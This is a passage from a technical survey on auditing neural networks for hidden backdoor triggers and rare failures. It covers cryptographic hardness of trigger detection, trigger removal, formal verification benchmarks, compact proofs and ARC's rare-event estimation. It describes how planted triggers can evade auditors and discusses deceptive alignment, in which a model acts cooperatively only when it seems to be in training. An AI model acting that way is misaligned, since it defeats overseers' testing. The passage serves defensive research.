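and differs from the plain formula x_n ∧ x_(n−1) on only one input, where every bit is 1 except the last. But Read's version nests the operations so that every gate receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight when the input is random. No combination looks unusual. In the simplified form above, the long AND is almost never 1, so the trigger would stand out. A defender might therefore have to rewrite a formula before checking it.

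Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and iO exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits in general, even if f\* differs from f on only one of 2^n inputs. In the dead-branch argument, the auditor couldn't tell whether a trigger existed, whereas here the defender is given the trigger and still can't recognise it. The attacker uses obfuscated pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random, so one changed output doesn't stand out. The defender loses only because her computing time is limited. With unlimited time she would win, since polynomial-size circuits have short descriptions and therefore a small VC dimension.

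Christiano and colleagues leave open whether logarithmic-depth circuits are efficiently defendable. These circuits can compute anything that constant-depth threshold circuits can, including a single forward pass of a limited-precision transformer. A general defence for them would therefore cover yes-or-no outputs of such a pass.

They study the game partly as an analogy for "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when there are signs that it is in training and differently otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because in deceptive alignment the unwanted behaviour would come from the training data and the architecture, and nothing would force it to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They are also wary of defences that rely on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system. A defence that is mechanistic or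 uses the training history might carry over better. In their proof about circuits, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily spot the trigger.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

It may be possible to make a trigger useless even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss having the client supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them. This would also stop the tampering in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, where the trainer manipulates only the random numbers in the first layer. Triggers would still exist in the resulting network, but the trainer wouldn't know any. However, proving that the training was done correctly takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the client must be able to specify the training method, which may be the expertise it wanted to buy.

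Further training is a less reliable defence. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten as a network of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and that gradient descent doesn't change. They also analyse smoothing, which averages the network's outputs over random points near the input. Smoothing protects against triggers that change an input by much less than the averaging radius, but an attacker who knows the radius can plant a trigger that makes a larger change.

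Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove triggers whatever their size, if the correct outputs follow a simple enough pattern. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to detect them. Their starting point is a method for correcting faulty programs. Take a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random number u and use

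$$x+y=(x+u)+(y-u) \pmod n$$

The program performs the three operations on the right. Each is correct with probability 0.85, so all three are correct about 61 per cent of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer, without having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

For networks, they require the defender's final outputs to be essentially the same as those of a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one. She doesn't have to trust the suspect network, but she must check on random examples that it is accurate on average. She must also assume something about the correct outputs, which the attacker must not control. The attacker may choose the input he wants to corrupt, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game it is drawn at random.

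In the simplest case, the correct outputs are close to a linear function of n real numbers, and ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To estimate the correct output at a suspicious point x\*, the defender picks two other points on a line with x\*, chosen so that each on its own is a uniformly random input. She queries the network at both points and extends the line through the two outputs to x\*. Both outputs are probably accurate because the network is accurate on nearly all inputs. She repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries only points near x\*, and the attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing the network's average accuracy.

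The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled examples. Learning the linear function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. But small errors in the network's outputs can grow by a factor of about n. If the errors in the true labels are ordinary noise, an improved method reduces this factor to about n^0.9 and prevents the attacker from pushing the average prediction in either direction. The method also works for polynomials of degree d, but errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d.

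Another method replaces the whole network, for functions of n bits when all inputs are equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether a particular set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose that every parity in the correct function has a weight of at least τ. If the network is accurate enough, each parity's weight in the network's function is within τ/2 of its correct value, whatever the attacker does on rare inputs. A known search algorithm queries the network to find all parities with weights of at least τ/2, and the defender then estimates their correct weights from fresh, correctly labelled data. The method works for shallow decision trees and for functions that depend on only a few bits.

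All these removal methods use only queries, so the colleague without the weights can apply them just as well as the auditor. They have no comparable guarantee for recognising images or writing text, where nobody has found such a simple mathematical pattern in the correct outputs.

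## Proving facts about all inputs from the weights

An auditor who has a network's weights can sometimes prove that it never misbehaves on any input in a region containing infinitely many inputs. Researchers call this neural network verification. A typical claim is that changing the brightness of each pixel in a particular photograph by up to 1/255 never changes the label the network gives it. An auditor who can only query the network can't prove such a claim with finitely many queries unless he knows something more about the function.

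### A network with two neurons

Take a network whose two inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

Both auditors want to know how large its output can be. The colleague tests a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 evenly spaced points and never sees more than 1. But another network could give the same million answers and still have a much higher peak. Let (a, b) be the centre of one of the tiny squares between grid points, and add

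$$10\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-2000\,(|x_1-a|+|x_2-b|)\bigr)$$

This is 0 at every grid point and 10 at (a, b). It takes only five more neurons, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The colleague could rule out such peaks if he knew how fast the output can change. For example, if the output can't change by more than 2 per unit of change in either input, his grid shows that the maximum is at most about 1.002. The auditor can get such a limit from the weights, but the colleague would have to assume it. Grids also become impractical with more inputs. Trying every combination of just two values for each of 784 pixels would take about 10^236 queries.

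The auditor's simplest method is to work out a range for each neuron. Both x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs at most 1 and f is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the first neuron reaches 1 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is 0, so they can't both reach 1 on the same input. Anything proved from a loose bound is still true, but the bound may be too weak to prove other true claims.

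To get the exact answer, she can consider separately whether each neuron is on (its input is positive) or off. In each case the output is a linear function, which is easy to maximise:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

So f never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 whenever x₁ = 1. But n neurons can have 2^n combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

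### Better bounds and fewer cases

Modern verifiers save most of this work by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a single number. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so each neuron outputs at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives

$$f(x_1,x_2)\le\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}=x_1+\tfrac12\le\tfrac32$$

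The lines record how each neuron depends on x₂, so x₂ cancels. This proves, without splitting the problem into cases, that the output never exceeds 1.5.

To lower the bound to 1, the auditor splits on the second neuron. If it is off, f is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1, so she doesn't need to split on the first neuron. If it is on, the bound is still 1.5, so she splits on the first neuron too and gets 2x₁ − 1 and x₁ − x₂, neither of which exceeds 1. She has checked three cases instead of four. In a larger network, settling one case early can eliminate an enormous number of others. This method is called branch and bound, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes earlier verifiers as branch-and-bound methods too.

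α,β-CROWN, the most successful current verifier, combines both ideas. It passes linear bounds through all the layers on a graphics processor and splits where they are too loose. A neuron that reduces the output needs a lower bound, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. The program adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β stands for multipliers that let it use the condition behind each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, to tighten the bounds further.

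### The worst case

As with circuits, no such method can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. They argued that this problem is NP-complete by translating 3-CNF formulas into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, each 0 or 1, then

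$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the values of y for all the clauses. This total equals the number of clauses exactly when the input satisfies the formula, so deciding whether it can get that high is as hard as satisfiability.

Their proof had gaps. Inputs can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, and the condition meant to keep them close to 0 or 1,

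$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\varepsilon)\le\varepsilon$$

also holds at x = 1/2. One could instead require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0, which within this range is true only at 0 and 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, but the program split on far fewer, so it did much better than the worst case. It proved, for instance, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Its running time depended heavily on the size of the region being checked. Around one input, it took six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 never alter the advice, and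 four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

### What verifiers can prove now

Developers of verifiers compare them in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks ranging from about 100 weights to about 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 problems (94 per cent). It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. It solved all the problems on sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights, which made up nearly a third of the total, and 91 per cent of the rest.

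The table shows its results on some of the problem sets:

| Networks | Weights | Claim to check | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice to aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for similar sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
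| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove facts about it. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons fixed as on or off. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. That rate would be lower on randomly chosen images, because the designers had removed those that simpler methods could settle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is hard to check because the designers had also removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems.

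Results on the sentence classifiers show what access to the weights adds. SobolBox, a tool that only queries the network, found 203 of the 662 counterexamples and reported no proofs. On other problem sets it did report that properties hold, but its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses the weights, found all 662 counterexamples by following gradients and proved 161 claims with linear bounds alone. α,β-CROWN, which also splits cases, proved 418. A better query-only tool might find more counterexamples than SobolBox did, but no such tool could supply the proofs.

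A verifier's success can depend on how someone has written a network as well as on what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed problems made with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by making neurons that were always on or always off switch within the region. For example, a neuron that is always on simply outputs its input z, and

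$$z=c+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-c)-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-z)$$

so two neurons that switch at z = c can replace it. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in this set, which also included some original networks, but the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved only 94. This rewriting is far weaker than cryptographic obfuscation, though it has a similar purpose.

Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer; α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round real numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

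### Why this doesn't reach frontier language models

A language model with 7 billion weights is 50 times larger than VGG16 and about 90,000 times larger than the competition's vision transformers. Those transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies quantities that all vary with the input. The bounds can then loosen from layer to layer until they prove nothing.

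Choosing a useful region of inputs is also difficult. For images, the region usually consists of slightly altered versions of one photograph, so the proof doesn't rule out a trigger outside that region. Text has no equally natural small changes. In the sentence problems, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the region is a box around the lists for various rewordings. The proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier that reads these numbers, not the language model that produces them.

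Finally, the auditor has to state the forbidden behaviour mathematically. "The aircraft should turn left" corresponds to one output being smaller than the others, but there is no such formula for "this answer helps someone commit a crime". She could use a second network to flag such answers, but she would then have proved only that the second network never flags any of the first network's answers.

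### Shorter proofs from a better understanding

The verifiers in the competition work without information about what any neuron is for. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding how a network works can shorten proofs about it. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

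By studying the weights, Gross and colleagues found that the head pays each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to into the output. The largest number therefore usually wins. They used different amounts of this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
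| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence, so the colleague could do it without the weights. The cubic proof needs only sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, the network's structure guarantees a correct answer on 12, 7, 40, 25 if the network is correct on every sequence that uses at most three of these numbers, has 40 as its largest number and ends in 25, such as 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. By reusing some intermediate results, this proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force.

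The sub-cubic proof also uses the explanation of attention. It groups all numbers far enough below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. This saves another factor of 16, but the proved accuracy falls because the explanation is only approximately true, and the proof has to assume that everything unexplained lowers accuracy as much as possible. Part of the loss has the same cause as in the two-neuron example, where separate bounds let x₂ be 0 and 1 at once. Without a trick that reduces this kind of looseness, the proof guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9 per cent.

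Gross and colleagues applied the same kind of proof to different networks and generally got better bounds for the networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is.

Random testing is a strong alternative to these proofs for measuring average accuracy. With 10,000 random sequences, the colleague can estimate a network's accuracy to within about 1.6 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. The cubic proof gives a lower figure, but that figure is certain if the proof contains no mistake. Neither result would rule out a trigger. A guarantee of 95.31 per cent still allows wrong answers on nearly 800,000 sequences.

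*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later work proved useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition and related operations, and that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. But people have had to write these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. The paper explores deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to describe a model's activations using a small number of features.

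Gross and colleagues describe another obstacle that automation wouldn't remove, which they call compounding structureless errors. When they approximated several of the network's matrices separately, each error was small. But they couldn't explain why the errors didn't reinforce one another, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors did. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

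## Estimating and explaining rare behaviour from the weights

Methods for proving how a network behaves on all inputs don't yet work for large language models, so an auditor might instead estimate how often a network misbehaves. She can do this without the weights by running the network on random inputs and counting the failures. Having the weights helps only if they allow a better estimate with the same amount of computation.

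### What sampling costs

Suppose a network misbehaves on a random input with probability p, and the colleague tries N random inputs. The proportion of failures he sees typically differs from p by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

so halving the error takes four times as many samples. This is cheap for common behaviour, but rare behaviour costs more, because he needs about 1/p samples to see a single failure and about 100/p to measure p to within 10 per cent.

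Suppose the probability p that a network fails on a random input is 10^−9. A tester who tries a million random inputs will almost certainly see no failures, and can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below about 3 × 10^−6, which is 3,000 times its true value. After a billion inputs, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the tester has seen no failures. Measuring p to within 10 per cent takes about 10^11 inputs, or three years at a thousand a second. But a service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail about once a day if the prompts resembled the tester's random inputs, and more often if some users were trying to make it fail.

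### Competing with sampling

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the goal it adopted in 2025, which is to estimate a network's average output from its weights using no more compute than sampling. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of failure.

In one of ARC's examples, a detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and an auditor can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent. If each holds with probability 10^−6, the probability of a flag is 10^−18. Someone who only tested the network would need about 10^18 samples to see one flag, but the auditor can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them.

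"Competitive with sampling" has a precise meaning. Running a network M on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. A competitive estimator takes no longer than those runs, up to a constant factor, and its estimate μ̂ satisfies, on average,

$$\bigl(\hat\mu-\mathbb{E}[M]\bigr)^2\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M]$$

ARC conjectures that every kind of network has such an estimator, provided the estimator also receives a suitable explanation of the particular network that is at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. An explanation could just contain the answer, so in the full version the estimator must give a separate average for each setting of a second input, and there are too many settings for the explanation to list every average. The estimator must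 also be "mechanistic", which means it deduces the average from the network's structure instead of assuming that tested inputs are typical. ARC has not formally defined this term. It expects that algorithms will use the explanations and that people often won't be able to understand them.

For example, suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, but a rough analysis suggests 50 per cent. Someone testing random inputs needs about 10,000 samples to notice the difference. If an explanation states that only the first 10 bits affect the output, an estimator can use it to run the circuit on all 1,024 settings of those bits and get the exact answer.

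The principle is compatible with cryptography. Nobody can feasibly tell whether any input makes the circuit C_y output 1, but an estimator can match sampling without breaking the generator. If exactly one of the 2^128 inputs makes C_y output 1, the average output is 2^−128, and an estimate of 0 has a squared error of 2^−256. The definition allows this error unless ε² is below 2^−128, and an estimator with a tolerance that small has time to try every input. However, an estimator that only matches sampling would be no better than sampling at detecting the trigger. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because it expects them to have more structure to exploit.

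### Passing a distribution through the layers

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply a method called cumulant propagation to fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with random weights. The inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers. The method never runs the network on any input. A simple version keeps track of the mean of each neuron and the covariance of each pair:

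1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. If the incoming values have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the results have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply the activation function, treating each neuron's input as normally distributed. For a ReLU neuron whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the output has mean σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, and variance of about 0.34σ². The covariance between two such neurons falls to about a quarter of its previous value.
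4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then report the mean of the output.

Errors enter because a neuron's input is usually not quite normally distributed. Take the small network

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two inner neurons each have variance 0.34, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.68, and the method estimates the average output as 0.40 × √0.68 ≈ 0.33. The true average is 0.28. The estimate is too high because the method treats the difference as normally distributed, but the difference is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. About 120 random samples would give an equally accurate estimate. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so its input is much closer to normal.

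Wu and colleagues reduce the remaining error by tracking higher cumulants. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means and second-order cumulants are covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer, its mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K. But there are n^K cumulants of order K, or about 17 million for n = 256 and K = 3. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store them that makes the method about n times faster. They also had to separately treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, because otherwise the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

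### Results on random networks

For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², if ε is small enough. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε².

In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers L like (L/n)^K, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Their comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously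 tried to optimise it.

The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding it. Their method estimated probabilities near 2 × 10^−6 with a relative error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no such event. The method beat every alternative they tried until probabilities fell to around 2 × 10^−8.

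The Alignment Research Center (ARC) eventually wants to train models to reduce estimates like these. In ordinary training, a very rare and dangerous event may never occur, so the model never learns to avoid it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim as inferring how often unacceptable behaviour occurs without a single example of it. Wu and colleagues have trained a tiny network this way to imitate another network, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

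Trained networks are the main difficulty, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important and the method would ignore them. One of ARC's ideas is to describe a trained network's weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which would give a compressed description of the network. ARC concedes that this wouldn't work as stated if the network began by applying a one-way function to its own weights, because the important structure might be in the function's output. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve estimates for random networks, calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

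### Rare outputs of small language models

For trained language models, researchers have used less ambitious methods that still run the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token next. They studied transformers with one, two and four layers, and drew each input token independently from a fixed distribution, such as one over fragments of Python code. They picked output tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. They compared the results with estimates from about 4.3 billion samples. Even these estimates are rough for the rarest tokens, since an event with probability 10^−9 should occur only about four times in that many samples.

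Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs a certain token only if three particular tokens appear at the start of the input, each with probability 1/1,000, so this happens once in a billion inputs. If the auditor instead includes each of the three tokens half the time, it happens once in eight inputs, and she counts each occurrence as 8 × 10^−9. The average is still 10^−9, but she needs far fewer samples. Wu and Hilton used gradients computed from the weights to decide which tokens to make more common. If the sampling never finds an input that produces the rare output, the estimate is 0.

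Activation extrapolation doesn't require an input that produces the rare token. Wu and Hilton's best version records the activations just before the final layer, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the rare token, and it can be wrong because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

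Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because training a model against importance-sampling estimates would amount to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them.

The ranking of methods also depends on the scoring rule. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of 0. They note that Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite, and an estimation method that works in stages. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those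 closest to producing the rare token, replaces the rest with varied copies of the ones it kept, and repeats. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the population would correspond to a probability of 10^−9.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias.

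By the dead-branch argument, none of these methods could reliably expose a trigger hidden with iO.

### Whether unlikely properties have explanations

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme assumes that the behaviour of networks has explanations that can be found. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates never send two different inputs to the same output.

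Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end this way, and for each, a random output would end in n zeros with probability 2^−n. If a random circuit behaved like a random function, the probability that it had property P would be about

$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}$$

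For n = 10 this is about 10^−445. Some circuits have the property by design. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length;
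- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation.

An accepted explanation needn't be a proof, because the 1 per cent allowance lets V accept some circuits without property P. If V had to reject every such circuit, the conjecture would be much stronger. It would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the doubtful claim that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

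The circuit C_y shows the difference. We can use it to build a reversible circuit that takes three 128-bit strings, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips every bit of the third unless C_y outputs 1 on the first. This circuit has property P exactly when C_y never outputs 1. If y is random, that is almost certainly true, but nobody knows a short proof. V could still accept an explanation that describes the circuit's structure, because that structure makes P plausible and very few random circuits have that structure. V might also accept the circuit when P is false.

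### What the conjecture would say about reading weights

If the conjecture is true, any circuit with this very unlikely property has some structure that a short explanation can point out. That would encourage people who try to explain networks from their weights, but the conjecture doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanation efficiently. It also covers only one property of one kind of circuit, although ARC hopes that something similar holds much more widely.

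If the conjecture is false, some circuits have the property without a short explanation that anyone could check. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, would take this as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and probably exist inside AI models. A refutation alone would not show this, because a few strange circuits would be enough to refute the conjecture, and training might never produce anything like them. ARC writes that a refutation might lead it to lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and to change its research direction.

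ARC's case for the conjecture rests mainly on Gowers's intuition that if a fact about a circuit is far too unlikely to be true by chance, something in the circuit's structure should account for it. ARC applies the same reasoning to trained networks, which make far smaller errors on their training data than random networks do. It has also experimented with small reversible circuits that have the property, and Neyman reports that looking at them made the reason immediately obvious. This is weak evidence about large circuits, which have much more room for obscure structure.

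The principle doesn't cover every surprising fact. Hilton explains that if someone checks about a thousand possibilities that each have a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten should turn out true for no reason. Only a count well above ten would need explaining. ARC doubts that anyone could prove the conjecture even if it is true, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has property P by pure luck.

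### Random neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted to ask the same question about neural networks with random weights. The question makes sense only if a random network behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. They found that whether it does depends on the activation function σ.

Suppose the weights are scaled so that the typical size of a neuron's input stays the same from layer to layer. If a neuron's inputs on two different network inputs are uncorrelated in one layer, their correlation in the next layer is

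$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}$$

where z is a standard normal variable. This is zero only if σ has an average of zero. For ReLU it is 1/π, or about 0.32. The correlation then rises to 0.49 and 0.60 in the next two layers and keeps approaching 1, so a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output on every input. Whether any input produces a certain kind of output is then no longer a question about an outrageous coincidence.

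Subtracting ReLU's average, 1/√(2π), from its output solves the problem. Small correlations then shrink by about a quarter in each layer. The S-shaped function tanh also works, because its average is already zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, in sufficiently wide networks, outputs become nearly independent as depth increases exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. But the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth, and the proof relies on an approximation for wide networks.

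In the version in Aaronson's talk, the network has 2n input bits and n outputs, and the unlikely property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. He suggests thinking of an all-negative output as the "kill all humans" outcome. With 2^(2n) inputs, this property is as unlikely as ARC's. The formal conjecture in the paper has only n input bits, so about 37 per cent of networks that behaved like random functions would have the property by chance. The conjecture therefore makes sense only with the larger number of inputs.

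It is an open question whether there is always short evidence that no input makes all the outputs negative, when that is true. Aaronson is sceptical. He thinks the default may be that a network with this unlikely property has it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He has no proof, and he and Dunbar take no position in their paper.

### A digest of the training run

An explanation that is hard to find in the final weights might be easier to build during training. Wu and colleagues expect that estimating the behaviour of networks that have been trained or deliberately tampered with will require information about how the weights were chosen. ARC has a version of its matching sampling principle in which a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds up the explanation as the weights change. This algorithm may take about as long as training, so it would roughly double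 the total computation.

Aaronson relays a question from Neyman about how much of the training history one would need to keep. Let x be a string of n² bits that contains the training data and all the random choices, and let f(x) be the trained model, a string of n bits. Some facts may depend only on f(x) but be feasible to compute only given x as well. Neyman asks whether there is always a digest of x, about as long as the model and efficient to compute during training, that makes all these facts feasible to compute.

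Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on the mathematics of RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large secret primes p and q, let b be a fixed number, and define the "trained model" as

$$f(x)=b^x \bmod N$$

The facts to compute are the values of c^x mod N, where c is any power of b. These depend only on f(x), because if c = b^j, then c^x is f(x) raised to the power j. But finding j from b and c is a discrete logarithm problem, which is believed to be hard. Someone who has x can compute c^x directly by repeated squaring, without knowing j.

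A short digest does exist, namely the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For instance, let N = 33 = 3 × 11, b = 2 and x = 1,234,567. Then (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20 and the digest is 7. The model is 2^7 mod 33 = 29, and for c = 4 the digest gives 4^7 mod 33 = 16, the same as 4^x mod 33. But when the primes are large, nobody knows how to compute this digest, or any other short one that works, without factoring N. The counterexample would fail against a large quantum computer, which could factor N.

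The counterexample doesn't refute ARC's version of the principle, which concerns averages of outputs that the network can compute quickly. A summary no longer than the model might also cover the facts auditors care about, even if none covers every fact. But if the counterexample holds, keeping only such a summary would sometimes lose information that the full training record makes usable.

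## What audits with and without access to internals have found

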